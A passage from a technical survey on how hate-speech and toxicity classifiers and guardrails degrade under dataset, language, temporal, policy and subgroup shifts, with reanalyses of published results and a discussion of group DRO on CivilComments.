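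This need not contradict Yoder and colleagues. They studied hate speech, which by definition attacks people for their identity, whereas much abuse of footballers may be about something like a missed penalty and read the same for a man or a woman. Macro F1 also averages over all four labels, so it can hide worse performance on abusive tweets. Only 43 of the 3,000 tweets in the test set for female footballers were abusive.

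For groups that rarely appear in training data, the two studies suggest that protection depends on how closely the abuse they receive resembles abuse of better-covered groups. Many groups are rare in this sense. In HateXplain, a widely used dataset, Zhang and colleagues found that the three most common target groups account for 44.4% of the labelled examples and the ten least common for 2.7% together. (How well research datasets match the groups that people actually attack on Twitter is a separate question.)

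A small amount of new data about a rare target can improve a classifier. When Williams and colleagues adapted a classifier from one of their four groups to another, 125 new tweets produced a notable gain in almost every case, and using more than 500 rarely added much. But those tweets came from training sets that the researchers had enriched with likely abuse. For female footballers, 16% of the training tweets were abusive, so 125 would include about 20 abusive ones. In a random sample, only 1.4% were abusive, so finding 20 would mean labelling almost 1,500 tweets.

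Training data about other groups also helps. Zhang and colleagues took 12 groups on which a small model did badly and fine-tuned the model separately for each, using about 2,000 texts about that group. The average F1 was 55.6%. When they trained the model on about 67,000 texts covering 34 groups, it reached 79.9% on the same 12. Much of this gain may come from having over 30 times as much data. When they used a different model and kept the training set at 10,000 texts, covering 34 groups instead of five raised average F1 across four benchmarks from 72.4% to 74.7%.

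### Separating the dataset from the language

Moving to another language adds a further source of error, which Ren, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tried to measure separately in *The Cross-Domain Generalization Cost of Offensive Language Detection*. They fine-tuned a multilingual version of BERT on OLID, a set of English tweets labelled as offensive or not, and tested it on English, French and Arabic posts from another collection, MLMA.

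Macro F1 was 0.795 on OLID's own test set and 0.431 on the English MLMA posts. Because both sets are in English, the researchers called the difference of 0.364 the "dataset effect". Scores fell by a further 0.065 in French and 0.177 in Arabic, which they attributed to language. They concluded that most of the loss comes from the dataset, particularly from different annotation standards.

However, the dataset effect combines differences in topic, definition of offensiveness and class balance. MLMA's creators searched for words related to identity, so its topics differ from OLID's. Ren and colleagues counted an MLMA post as offensive unless its only label was "normal", so a post labelled just "fearful" would count. About a third of the OLID tweets are offensive, compared with 88.2% of the English MLMA posts, and macro F1 changes with class balance even when error rates stay the same.

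One can estimate the effect of class balance from the published figures. On OLID, the classifier caught 67.9% of offensive tweets and, based on its macro F1, correctly classified about 90% of the others as inoffensive. At those rates, 1,000 English MLMA posts would produce 599 true positives, 283 false negatives, 12 false positives and 106 true negatives. F1 would be 0.80 for the offensive class and 0.42 for the inoffensive class, for a macro F1 of 0.61. The table repeats the calculation for the other languages.

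| MLMA posts | English | French | Arabic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offensive share | 88.2% | 79.6% | 72.7% |
| Macro F1 expected at OLID's error rates | 0.61 | 0.68 | 0.72 |
| Actual macro F1 | 0.431 | 0.366 | 0.254 |
| Loss that class balance does not explain | 0.18 | 0.32 | 0.47 |
| Extra loss compared with English | – | 0.14 | 0.29 |

Class balance accounts for about half of the dataset effect. The classes are more evenly balanced in the French and Arabic posts than in the English ones, which should have raised their scores, so the original subtraction understates the loss from language. Correcting for this about doubles the estimated loss for French and raises it to 0.29 for Arabic, which is more than the 0.18 that remains for topics and definitions together.

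The corrected figures are still rough, since the three sets of MLMA posts may differ in more than language and class balance. Comparing classifiers on the same posts avoids the problem of class balance. Ren and colleagues did this when they fine-tuned their classifier on 500 MLMA posts in each language, which raised macro F1 by 0.08 in English, 0.24 in French and 0.43 in Arabic.

This adaptation lowered the classifier's score on OLID from 0.795 to between 0.435 and 0.655, depending on the language of the new posts. When the researchers instead trained on OLID and MLMA data together, using far more MLMA posts, the OLID score fell by only three to four points.

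*When Does Hate Transfer?* (2026) extends the comparison to 14 languages. It trains a classifier on each language, tests it on the other 13, and compares the results with those of classifiers trained on the test language.

### From public datasets to a company's own traffic

A company's traffic may be unlike any public dataset. *A Holistic Approach to Undesired Content Detection in the Real World* (Markov, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) describes how OpenAI built a classifier to moderate the use of its language models. The texts customers sent were usually much longer than those in public datasets, which often come from Twitter or Wikipedia. The customers' texts also often included few-shot prompts, which give a model several worked examples of a task. OpenAI's categories of unwanted content differed from those of the public datasets as well.

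Some of the resulting errors came from text features unrelated to abuse. For example, an early version of the classifier gave high hate scores to texts containing the "#" symbol, probably because many of its hateful training examples were short tweets.

The researchers compared several training sets on the same sample of OpenAI's traffic. One contained about 90,000 public texts, including web pages that OpenAI's annotators had labelled. The largest added 69,000 synthetic examples and 60,000 labelled texts from the traffic. They also tried adversarial training, in which a second network learns to distinguish public texts from company traffic while the classifier learns to represent texts in ways that make this harder. This used 100,000 texts from the traffic without their labels. The table gives average precision.

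| Category | Public texts | Public texts with adversarial training | Public, synthetic and labelled company texts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hateful | 0.417 | 0.491 | 0.843 |
| Violence | 0.490 | 0.529 | 0.640 |
| Harassment | 0.258 | 0.369 | 0.453 |
| Self-harm | 0.063 | 0.281 | 0.621 |

The adversarial training could not have taught the classifier OpenAI's definitions, so its gains are evidence that unfamiliar text caused part of the loss. The larger gains from the full training set may have come from more data, more familiar texts or labels that followed OpenAI's rules. Synthetic examples alone raised the score for hate to 0.551.

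Only 0.17% of the traffic was hateful, so labelling a random sample would have been a slow way to find hateful examples. OpenAI therefore used active learning, in which the current classifier helps choose the texts that people label next. In the experiment, the classifier scored 500,000 texts in each of three rounds, and the researchers selected about 2,000 for labelling. Some were random, some had high scores, and some had scores near 0.5, where the classifier was least certain. Hateful texts made up 3.09% of the selection, 18 times their share of a random sample. Across all categories, active learning found 10 to 22 times as much unwanted content as random sampling.

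Active learning can miss hate against rare targets. If the classifier confidently scores an unfamiliar kind of hate as harmless, people will see it only among the randomly selected texts. Even if all 2,000 texts were selected at random, only three or four would be hateful.

### Classifiers that screen prompts

Developers now often place a classifier, called a guardrail, between users and a language model to screen prompts and replies. In *Triaging Threats to Specialized Guardrails*, Mo, Wen and colleagues (2026) tested several guardrails on GuardZoo, a benchmark of 32,460 examples from nine existing datasets. Its 15 categories of unsafe content include hate speech, cyberattacks and self-harm. Three language models labelled every example under a single scheme, and human annotators settled the 12,327 cases where the models disagreed. Differences between the original datasets' definitions should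 therefore affect the results less than in most cross-dataset tests.

The researchers fine-tuned guardrails on seven of the datasets and held out the other two, ToxicChat (conversations between users and a chatbot) and the public test set that OpenAI released with its moderation classifier. The table includes their own system, RouteGuard, which sends each conversation to one or more specialised classifiers. F1 scores are for the unsafe class.

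| Guardrail | F1, familiar sources | F1, held-out sources | Accuracy, familiar sources | Accuracy, held-out sources |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RouteGuard-8B | 91.5% | 66.3% | 89.2% | 87.1% |
| LlamaGuard3-8B | 90.5% | 66.1% | 88.2% | 84.8% |
| ShieldGemma-9B | 90.9% | 65.6% | 88.6% | 83.9% |
| Qwen3Guard-8B | 91.3% | 36.9% | 89.0% | 81.5% |

RouteGuard's F1 fell by 25 points while its accuracy fell by only two, which suggests that unsafe texts were rarer in the held-out data. The published scores make it possible to work out roughly how much rarer. If E is the error rate, the share of all texts that a guardrail correctly flags is:

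correctly flagged share = F1 · E / (2 · (1 − F1))

The true share of unsafe texts must lie between this figure and this figure plus E. Combining the limits from all the tested guardrails puts the unsafe share at 58–63% for the familiar sources and 15–24% for the held-out ones.

If RouteGuard had kept the same error rates, this change alone would have reduced its F1 to between 59% and 76%. Its actual F1 of 66.3% is within that range, so the drop is not evidence that it handled the new texts worse overall.

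Qwen3Guard did much worse than class balance can explain. It caught at least 91% of unsafe texts from familiar sources but only 23–35% from held-out sources, according to the same calculation. Its F1 on the familiar sources had been within a point of the other three.

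## When the meaning of words or the rules change

In concept shift, the correct label changes for at least some of the texts that a classifier meets in use:

P_dev(y | x) ≠ P_dep(y | x)

Suppose 10% of annotators would have called a text abusive when developers built a classifier, but 90% would now. Reweighting the training data cannot fix this, because the labels would still be outdated. The developers need new labels but may not realise it, because monitoring unlabelled text cannot reveal that annotators would now label it differently.

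In *No Time Like the Present*, Justen, Müller and Niemann (2022) call a change in the correct label for a given text "real concept drift". They contrast it with "virtual" drift, in which the incoming texts or the share of abuse changes. One of their examples of real drift is a newspaper whose managers decide to block fewer comments. The correct label can also change because words acquire new meanings or because the same words come from different speakers.

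### New meanings for old words

"Gammon", a word for a cut of pork, became a British insult for red-faced, usually older and right-wing men. Suppose 1% of posts containing the word were abusive in 2010 and 70% were in 2018. For a classifier that looks only at the word, this is a large concept shift.

For a classifier that reads the whole post, the concept shift is much smaller. "Roast gammon for dinner" is harmless in both years. "Another gammon shouting about Brexit" is an insult, but hardly anyone would have written it in 2010, so its appearance is covariate shift. Only ambiguous posts, such as "Look at that gammon", would be labeled differently in the two years. *HALTT* (Franzese, Benamara and colleagues, 2026), a lexicon of words that acquired a derogatory sense, lists 19 English words that also kept their harmless meanings, including "snowflake" and "ratchet". A developer therefore cannot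 simply add such words to a blocklist.

Newer language models recognise many new meanings of words. *New Terms, New Toxicity* (Cui, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compiles 974 Chinese terms that look harmless but have acquired a toxic use, such as "Android" for a person of low status. Of 490 toxic sentences containing such terms, Perspective detected 5.9%, GPT-4o 55.8% and Gemini 3 Flash 91.8%.

Cui and colleagues also trained a small model to search the web for unfamiliar terms. It detected 92.9% of toxic examples, compared with 62.1% for the same model with neither this training nor access to search, and wrongly flagged two of 134 harmless sentences. The test favours searching because the researchers included only terms whose toxic meaning appeared on the first page of Google results.

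### Different rules for the same text

Platforms and datasets define abuse differently, so moving a classifier between them can change which labels are correct. Chance and Chang (2026) compare the written policies of several moderation systems in *Policy Over Purpose*. Llama Guard 3's hate category covers text that demeans or dehumanises people because of characteristics such as race. The policy for Google's ShieldGemma explicitly prohibits racial slurs but allows positive references to a protected group. Someone who greets a friend with a reclaimed slur does not break the first rule, but it is unclear whether they break the second.

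Changing the definition of hate can greatly change how many posts are labelled hateful. In *ParsHate* (Bokaei, Magdy and Webber, 2026), annotators labelled 31% of 10,000 Persian tweets as hateful. Their definition included hostility towards political and occupational groups, which accounted for 80% of the hateful tweets. OpenAI's moderation policy defines hate by a list of characteristics that includes race, gender and religion but not politics or occupation. Under that definition, about 6% of the same tweets would be hateful.

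If a new rule is only stricter or more lenient about the same kinds of text, changing the classifier's threshold may be enough. But if political insults stop counting as hate while ethnic insults still count, the classifier has to rank the texts differently, and changing the threshold doesn't change the ranking.

Another approach is to give the classifier the rules along with the text. Platforms are moving towards this as Jigsaw retires Perspective, because they can include their policy in a language model's prompt. A change of rules then becomes a change in the input, which the model can handle if it follows the policy. Chance and Chang tested this with reclaimed slurs and found that adding definitions of reclaimed and derogatory use to the prompt changed the models' explanations more than their decisions.

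### The same words from a different speaker

A reclaimed slur can be abusive from an outsider and friendly from a member of the group. If s is the speaker's group, the chance that a text is abusive is an average over the people who might have written it:

P(y | x) = Σ_s P(s | x) · P(y | x, s)

Suppose a sentence containing a slur is abusive 90% of the time when an outsider writes it and 5% of the time when a member of the targeted group does. In the development data, outsiders wrote 80% of the examples of this sentence, so it is abusive 0.8 × 0.90 + 0.2 × 0.05 = 73% of the time. On a forum where outsiders write only 10% of the examples, the figure is 0.1 × 0.90 + 0.9 × 0.05 = 13.5%. A classifier that uses only the text should now let the sentence through, even though the slur's meaning hasn't changed for either kind of speaker.

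This is concept shift relative to the text alone, because P(y | x) has changed. If the input also includes the speaker's group, it is covariate shift, because P(y | x, s) is still 90% for outsiders and 5% for members, and only the mix of speakers has changed. In principle, a classifier that knew the speaker's group could therefore learn a rule that works in both places.

Annotators may disagree on a post's label even when they know the speaker's group. For *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)*, Chance, Pattichis and colleagues (2026) asked 21 people from LGBTQIA+, Black and women's communities to judge posts containing slurs against their own communities. The annotators said whether they would report each post as hate speech if its author belonged to the group, and whether they would if the author did not. Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and about 0 for chance, was only 0.18 for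 member authors and 0.15 for outsiders.

There were few annotators, and they came from networks of AI researchers, so they may not represent their communities. Still, if community members disagree this much when they know the author's group, P(y | x, s) will often be closer to 50% than to 5% or 90%. The label may also depend on the audience, the relationship between the people involved and the reader's experience. Adding each piece of context can remove some of the apparent concept shift, but the developer then needs training examples that include it.

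Platforms also rarely know a speaker's group. *AIWizards at MULTIPRIDE* (2026) describes a classifier that uses a language model's estimate, based on a tweet and its author's profile, of whether the author is LGBTQ+. On Italian and Spanish tweets, it did about as well as a BERT classifier without the estimate. This may be because a guess based partly on the tweet adds little information to it. Guessing users' sexuality also raises privacy concerns.

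### Do classifiers get worse over time?

Some of the best-known evidence that abuse classifiers perform worse over time comes from Italian tweets about immigrants, Muslims and Roma. Justen and colleagues report that the F1 score of a BERT model trained on older tweets fell by 0.227 between September 2018 and February 2019, and that of a simpler classifier fell by 0.284.

But the share of hateful tweets in the monthly test sets also fell, from 32.5% to 8.6%. In September, the BERT model had a recall of 53.5% and a precision of 60%, which implies a false positive rate of about 17%. If its error rates had stayed the same, its F1 in February would have been 0.32, close to the actual 0.33. The same calculation for the simpler classifier gives 0.25, and its actual score was 0.26. The fall in prevalence is therefore enough to explain the whole decline in F1.

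Comparing classifiers on the same month's tweets gives better evidence. The table shows the BERT model's macro F1 on the February tweets after training on different data.

| Training data | Number of tweets | Macro F1 |
|---|---|---|
| 2015 to 2017 | 11,009 | 0.587 |
| January 2019 only | 2,000 | 0.673 |
| September 2018 to January 2019 | 9,991 | 0.679 |
| Both the older tweets and the five recent months | 21,000 | 0.667 |

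Recent data helped far more than additional data. Part of the advantage may again come from prevalence, since hateful tweets made up 9.8% of the January data, close to February's 8.6%, but about 22% of the older data.

In *Examining Temporal Bias in Abusive Language Detection*, Jin, Mu and colleagues (2023) split each of five datasets twice, once at random and once by date, with the oldest posts for training and the newest for testing. They kept the prevalence of abuse the same in both splits. The table shows macro F1 for RoBERTa, a variant of BERT, on the English datasets and for BERT on the others.

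| Dataset | Period | Random split | Split by date | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waseem and Hovy (English) | 33 months | 83.3 | 66.3 | 16.9 |
| Sanguinetti (Italian) | 26 months | 74.9 | 65.1 | 9.7 |
| Pereira (Spanish) | 10 months | 73.4 | 72.7 | 0.8 |
| Jiang (Chinese) | 8 years | 77.5 | 76.8 | 0.7 |
| Founta (English) | 10 days | 88.5 | 88.0 | 0.5 |

The Chinese dataset covers the longest period but shows almost no loss, so time alone does not cause decay. Jin and colleagues attribute most of the losses to changes in topic. In the Waseem and Hovy data, many of the later abusive tweets were about contestants on an Australian cooking show, who hardly appeared in the earlier ones. A random split puts tweets about the show, and tweets by the same accounts, in both the training and test sets, which could explain some of the difference.

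Justen and colleagues found a similar effect in comments on a German newspaper's website. They trained one classifier on comments from November 2018 to November 2019 and another on the same number of comments from the whole period up to June 2020. On the same later comments, the first scored an F1 of 0.590 and the second 0.632. The gap grew from 0.04 in November 2019 to 0.10 in June 2020, as words such as "corona" and "lockdown" became common. These words mostly reflect new topics, and the comparison does not show that old words had changed their meaning.

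Bokaei and colleagues tested a more recent model, GPT-5, on their Persian tweets without training it for the task. Its macro F1 was 59.9 on tweets from 2013 and 90.6 on those from 2022. Hate became more common over the decade, but that would explain only a few points of the difference. Outdated training labels cannot explain it either, because a Llama 3 model trained on tweets from all ten years also scored much lower on tweets from 2013 (64.0) than on those from 2022 (90.3). The early tweets may be harder to classify, and Bokaei and colleagues found that the vocabulary in them was more varied.

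The age of the training data had some effect. A Llama 3 model trained on tweets from 2020 to 2023 scored 6 to 12 points below the model trained on all years when tested on tweets from 2013 to 2015, but only 2 points below it on tweets from 2022.

### Twenty models and six years of posts

*Hatevolution* (Di Bonaventura, McGillivray and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 models, ranging from small open models to GPT-4o and Perspective. It first scored them on 3,000 English Reddit posts from a Singaporean dataset, separately for each year from 2017 to 2022. GPT-4o had the highest average macro F1, at 0.71.

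For most models, F1 on hateful posts fell over the period while F1 on harmless posts rose. The F1 of mT0-large, an open multilingual model, fell from 0.50 to 0.38 on hateful posts and rose from 0.55 to 0.63 on harmless ones. Di Bonaventura and colleagues suggest that the models rely on older associations, such as "gammon" with ham, and miss newer ones. The researchers did not try to separate changes in meaning from changes in topic.

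A fall in prevalence would produce the same pattern, and the published scores show that there was one. FLAN-T5-small, a small Google model, had an F1 of zero on hateful posts every year. For a model that calls every post harmless, F1 on the harmless class depends only on the prevalence π:

F1 (harmless) = 2(1 − π) / (2 − π)

FLAN-T5-small's score on this class rose from 0.671 to 0.828, which implies that the share of hateful posts fell from about 50% to 29%. The table shows how much of the decline in other models' F1 on hateful posts this smaller share would cause if their error rates had stayed the same.

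| Model | 2017 | 2022, expected from prevalence alone | 2022, actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.76 | 0.63 | 0.60 |
| FLAN-T5-xl | 0.75 | 0.64 | 0.56 |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 0.68 | 0.50 | 0.53 |
| mT0-large | 0.50 | 0.38 | 0.38 |
| Perspective | 0.49 | 0.46 | 0.44 |

Prevalence explains all of the decline for mT0-large and GPT-3.5-turbo, most of it for GPT-4o, and a little over half for the other two models. GPT-4o caught about 80% of the hateful posts in both years, so it does not seem to have missed newer forms of hate more often. The scores imply that there were only about 120 posts from 2017, so some of the remaining differences may be due to chance.

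In their other experiment, Di Bonaventura and colleagues used 341 pairs of sentences with the same meaning. One sentence in each pair contained a recent coinage, such as "doomscrolling", in place of an ordinary word. A robust model should give both sentences the same label. Six of the 20 models gave them different labels in more than 10% of pairs, and the highest rate was 16%. GPT-4o did so in 9.4% of pairs and Perspective in 2.9%.

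A low rate can be misleading. Three models never changed their label because they gave every sentence the same one. The early model DeepSeek LLM-7b also had a rate of 0%, but it gave a usable answer to only about 2% of the sentences with new words.

This experiment tests how models handle unfamiliar words, which is covariate shift because the meaning and the correct label stay the same. It also lacks a comparison with ordinary synonyms. A model that changes its label in 9% of pairs might do so just as often when "sofa" replaces "couch".

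Di Bonaventura and colleagues then asked whether models that do well on fixed benchmarks also do well on these two tests. They used Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 if two tests rank the models identically and −1 if the rankings are reversed. The table shows their results, with 90% confidence intervals, beside correlations recalculated from the paper's macro F1 scores.

| Benchmark | Yearly test, published | Yearly test, recalculated | New-word test, published | New-word test, recalculated |
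|---|---|---|---|---|
| HateCheck | −0.27 (−0.59 to 0.13) | 0.70 | −0.07 (−0.44 to 0.32) | 0.66 |
| Dynabench | −0.15 (−0.50 to 0.24) | 0.70 | −0.31 (−0.61 to 0.08) | 0.65 |
| HateXplain | −0.25 (−0.58 to 0.14) | 0.75 | −0.19 (−0.53 to 0.21) | 0.68 |
| Implicit Hate Corpus | −0.28 (−0.60 to 0.11) | 0.66 | 0.19 (−0.20 to 0.53) | 0.57 |

Di Bonaventura and colleagues conclude that fixed benchmarks do not reliably predict performance as language changes. Even the published figures are weak evidence for this, because every interval includes zero, and the recalculated correlations suggest the opposite. Models that do well on the fixed benchmarks tend to do well on the yearly posts too, and the smallest models are near the bottom of almost every ranking.

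### How to isolate changed meaning

None of these experiments measures the effect of changed meaning on its own. A study that did so would need to keep topics, prevalence and labelling rules the same while the meaning of particular words changed. It could proceed as follows:

1. Choose words that acquired an abusive sense at a known time, such as those in HALTT, and comparison words from similar topics whose meanings stayed the same.
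2. Collect posts containing both sets of words from before and after the change. Have the same annotators label them all under one set of rules, and give each period the same mix of topics and the same share of abuse.
3. Train one classifier on the earlier posts and another on an equal number of later posts, then test both on a separate set of later posts.
4. Subtract the later classifier's advantage on the comparison words from its advantage on the changed words.

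If the later classifier were 15 points more accurate on the changed words and 5 points more accurate on the comparison words, the 10-point difference would be an estimate of the effect of new meanings. Some of those 10 points would still come from new kinds of text, like the post about Brexit, rather than from new labels for old texts.

Measuring concept shift in the strict sense requires two sets of labels for the same texts. For language change, annotators could judge ambiguous posts as if written in 2010 and again as if written in 2020. For a change of rules, they could label one sample under both policies. Chance and colleagues applied this design to speaker identity by asking about the same posts twice, first with a group member as the author and then with an outsider. The share of texts whose majority label changes directly measures the shift.

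## Group mentions as a shortcut to the toxic label

A classifier can fail on comments about a group just because some kinds of comment become more or less common, even if words keep their meaning and the labelling rules stay the same. This is called subpopulation shift. Each kind of comment's share of the data changes, but the texts within each kind do not, and every kind in the deployment data also occurs in the development data.

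Accuracy on any mixture of groups is a weighted average of the accuracies on each group, so it cannot be lower than the accuracy on the worst group. A classifier with a worst-group accuracy of 70% will be at least 70% accurate however the groups' shares of the data change, as long as the texts within each group stay the same.

### How the shortcut forms

In 2018 Lucas Dixon and colleagues at Jigsaw described the problem in *Measuring and Mitigating Unintended Bias in Text Classification*, which studied a classifier trained on Wikipedia comments. People often mention groups such as gay people and Muslims to attack them, so words for these groups appeared unusually often in toxic comments. The classifier learned to treat the words themselves as signs of toxicity.

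Civil Comments, a collection of 1.8 million comments on news articles, has the same imbalance. Borkan, Dixon and colleagues released it for studying this problem in *Nuanced Metrics for Measuring Unintended Bias with Real Data for Text Classification* (2019). Overall, 8% of the comments are toxic, compared with 15% of those that mention men and 28% of those that mention gay or lesbian people. Crowd workers labeled about 450,000 of the comments for the identities mentioned. *Reading Between the Demographic Lines* (Reichert, Qiu and Bayrooti, 2019) uses 405,130 of these. In that subset, 11% of comments are toxic, with a rate of 14.9% among those that mention an identity and 6.8% among the rest.

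Bayes' rule shows how a mention affects the score. Suppose 30% of the training comments that mention a certain group are toxic, and that a comment contains wording, such as a sarcastic phrase, that triples the odds of toxicity. The calculation is:

odds = (0.30 / 0.70) × 3 = 1.29, or a probability of 56%

Now suppose members of the group use the classifier on their own forum, where only 2% of the comments that mention the group are toxic:

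odds = (0.02 / 0.98) × 3 = 0.061, or a probability of 6%

With a threshold of 0.5, the classifier would flag every such comment, and about 94% of those flags would be wrong. If 7% of the training comments that didn't mention the group were toxic, a comment with the same wording but no mention of the group would score 18%.

A given comment has the same correct label in the training data and in deployment, but the share of toxic comments among those with the same group mention and wording differs between the two. The mention was useful evidence in the training data, so a classifier trained to minimize errors there will use it.

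The prior correction for label shift would not solve this, because it multiplies the odds for every comment by the same number. Here the odds need to fall only for comments that mention the group.

The example is a subpopulation shift only if the groups are defined by both mention and label. Harmless comments that mention Muslims, for instance, can be a fixed group if they read the same in both places. Grouping by mention alone doesn't give a fixed group, because the toxic share of comments that mention Muslims has changed.

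Photographs allow a more direct test of a shortcut, because researchers can change the background without changing the subject. *Fisher-Glass Learning* (Mansouri, 2026) trained classifiers to tell waterbirds from landbirds using photos in which waterbirds usually appeared against water. The classifiers' accuracy on waterbirds was 93.2% when the birds were moved onto other water backgrounds, but 40.6% when the same birds were moved onto land backgrounds.

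### Measuring a shift in scores

Borkan and colleagues proposed three versions of the AUC to show how mentioning a group affects a classifier's ranking of comments. The first uses only comments that mention the group. The other two compare those comments with the "background", the comments that do not mention it.

| Measure | Toxic comments from | Harmless comments from | A low value means |
|---|---|---|---|
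| Subgroup AUC | the group | the group | The classifier confuses toxic and harmless comments about the group |
| BPSN AUC (background positive, subgroup negative) | the background | the group | Harmless comments about the group score too high |
| BNSP AUC (background negative, subgroup positive) | the group | the background | Toxic comments about the group score too low |

Suppose two harmless comments about a group score 0.5 and 0.7, and two toxic ones score 0.8 and 0.95. The subgroup AUC is 1. But if two toxic background comments score 0.6 and 0.9, one of the four pairs is in the wrong order (0.6 against 0.7), so the BPSN AUC is 0.75. No single threshold can separate toxic from harmless comments in both sets.

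Borkan and colleagues used these measures to compare an early version of Perspective with a later one. They first tested both on 77,000 simple sentences built from templates. For sentences containing "homosexual", the early version had a subgroup AUC of 0.98 but a BPSN AUC of 0.43. It could tell toxic from harmless sentences about gay people, but it scored harmless sentences about them above toxic sentences about other people more than half the time.

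Before releasing the later version, Jigsaw had added harmless text containing some of the affected words to the training data. The BPSN AUC rose from 0.57 to 0.84 for "gay" and to 0.91 for "homosexual". On real comments, the improvement was mostly limited to those under 100 characters, where the original imbalance had been greatest and Jigsaw had added the most text. Scores did not improve for comments mentioning Black or Asian people, groups for which Jigsaw had added no such text. This pattern is good evidence that the imbalance in the training data caused at least part of the problem.

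### CivilComments and its sixteen groups

For WILDS, Koh and colleagues turned the comments with identity annotations into a standard test, CivilComments-WILDS. It has 269,038 comments for training, 45,180 for choosing settings (validation) and 133,782 for testing. The three sets come from different articles, so a classifier cannot do well just by memorising what people said about a particular story. At least ten crowd workers judged the toxicity of each comment, and the majority decided the label.

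The test covers eight identities: male, female, LGBTQ, Christian, Muslim, other religions, Black and White. Comments about each identity are split into toxic and harmless, giving sixteen groups, and a classifier's score is its accuracy on the group where it is least accurate. Accuracy on a toxic group is the true positive rate for that identity, and accuracy on a harmless group is one minus the false positive rate. Separating the labels matters because a classifier could be equally accurate on comments about two identities while wrongly flagging harmless comments about one and missing abuse of the other.

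As in most test data, the identities are those that a comment mentions, not those of its author.

Koh and colleagues fine-tuned DistilBERT, a compact version of BERT, using standard training. Its average accuracy was 92.2%, but its worst-group accuracy was 56.0%. It did particularly badly on toxic comments that mention other religions, classifying only 57.4% correctly. The low worst-group accuracy therefore mainly reflects missed abuse, whereas a shortcut from group mentions to the toxic label would mostly cause false flags.

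### Training for the worst group

Ordinary training looks for the model settings θ that minimise the average loss, where the loss ℓ measures how far each prediction is from its label:

minimise over θ: (1/n) Σ_i ℓ(θ; x_i, y_i)

Group distributionally robust optimisation, or group DRO, minimises the largest of the groups' average losses instead. Writing L_g(θ) for the average loss in group g:

minimise over θ: max_g L_g(θ)

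In *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (2019), Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues introduced an efficient way to do this. The algorithm gives each group a weight w_g and alternates between two updates. It raises the weights of groups with high losses, then adjusts the model to reduce the weighted loss:

w_g ← w_g · exp(η L_g) / Σ_h w_h · exp(η L_h)

θ ← θ − α Σ_g w_g ∇L_g(θ)

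The step size η controls how fast the weights change, and α how fast the model changes. The gradient ∇L_g is the direction of model change that raises group g's loss fastest. The table shows one update of the weights for four invented groups, starting from equal weights with η = 1.

| Group | Share of training data | Loss | Old weight | New weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless, no mention | 82% | 0.1 | 0.25 | 0.18 |
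| Toxic, no mention | 6% | 0.6 | 0.25 | 0.29 |
| Harmless, mentions the group | 9% | 0.7 | 0.25 | 0.32 |
| Toxic, mentions the group | 3% | 0.3 | 0.25 | 0.21 |

The average loss is only 0.19, because most comments are in the easy first group. Ordinary training would give harmless comments that mention the group 9% of the weight, in line with their share of the data. Group DRO now gives them 32%, so they will affect the next model update more than any other group will.

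Group DRO does not help if the model can fit every training example perfectly, because every group's training loss is then close to zero and there is no worst group left to improve. Sagawa and colleagues found this with photos of faces, where ordinary training and group DRO both had a worst-group accuracy of 41.1%. When they stopped training early, before the model could memorise the rare examples, worst-group accuracy was 88.3% with group DRO and 25.0% with ordinary training.

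"Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts" tested group DRO on deciding whether one sentence contradicts another, not on toxic comments. Words like "never" often appear in contradictions, so a model can use them as a shortcut. With early stopping, group DRO raised worst-group accuracy from 66.0% to 77.7%, while average accuracy fell from 82.8% to 81.4%.

### Results on CivilComments

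Group DRO also helped on CivilComments, but most of the gain did not depend on knowing which comments mentioned which groups. Koh and colleagues compared several ways of training the same model:

| Training method | Average accuracy | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 92.2% | 56.0% |
| Equal sampling of toxic and harmless comments | 89.8% | 69.2% |
| Group DRO with two groups, toxic and harmless | 90.2% | 69.1% |
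| Equal sampling of four groups (toxic or harmless, mentioning Black people or not) | 89.2% | 66.2% |
| Group DRO with the same four groups | 89.9% | 70.0% |

Sampling toxic and harmless comments equally, without using the identity annotations, accounts for 13 of the 14 points that group DRO gained. About 11% of the comments are toxic, so equal sampling multiplies the odds of toxicity in the training data by about eight. By the formula for prior correction, this is like lowering the classification threshold from 0.5 to about 0.11. The classifier then catches more abuse against every group, including the abuse against other religions that it had been missing.

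The shortcut is easier to see in the results for each identity. The table combines the published accuracies of the two-group DRO classifier with the number of test comments in each group.

| Identity mentioned | Toxic share of comments | Harmless comments wrongly flagged | Toxic comments missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Christian | 9% | 7% | 31% |
| Female | 14% | 10% | 26% |
| Other religions | 15% | 13% | 28% |
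| Male | 15% | 12% | 25% |
| Muslim | 23% | 19% | 28% |
| LGBTQ | 27% | 24% | 26% |
| White | 28% | 27% | 21% |
| Black | 32% | 28% | 20% |

The false positive rate rises almost in step with the share of comments that are toxic, and the classifier misses the least abuse where toxicity is most common. This would happen if mentioning some identities raised any comment's score. It could also happen because harmless comments about race are closer to the borderline, or because annotators disagree about them more.

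The false positives would matter most in a community where people discuss their own group. If only 2% of comments mentioning Black people were toxic and the error rates stayed the same, the classifier would flag 29% of these comments, and about one flag in 18 would be right.

Newer methods have improved on group DRO only slightly. Jo, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Transport Reweighting for Robust Learning under Spurious Correlations and Label Noise*, compare results on CivilComments:

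| Method | Identity annotations needed | Average accuracy | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | None | 92.1% | 58.6% |
| Group DRO | Training and validation data | 89.9% | 69.0% |
| GIC (2024) | Validation data | 90.0% | 72.5% |
| POTER (2026) | Validation data | 89.9% | 71.0% |
| LEIA (2026) | Validation data | 90.9% | 72.9% |

POTER, the researchers' own method, builds a reference set from validation examples in under-represented groups, then gives more weight to training examples that resemble reference examples with the same label. LEIA, the best method in the comparison, slightly adjusts an already trained classifier.

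The best result in 2026 is only 0.4 points above the best in 2024, too small a difference to mean much. The smallest of the sixteen groups has 520 test comments, so an accuracy of around 70% on it is uncertain by about four points either way. On the bird photos, however, POTER raised worst-group accuracy from 62.6% to 90.9%. Toxic-comment classification may be harder to improve because annotators disagree about the comments and one comment can mention several groups.

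### Looking for a rule that works everywhere

Invariant risk minimisation (IRM) tries to remove shortcuts by comparing several sets of training data, called environments. It looks for features of the text for which the same classifier is best in every environment. A feature whose link to the label varies across environments should fail this test.

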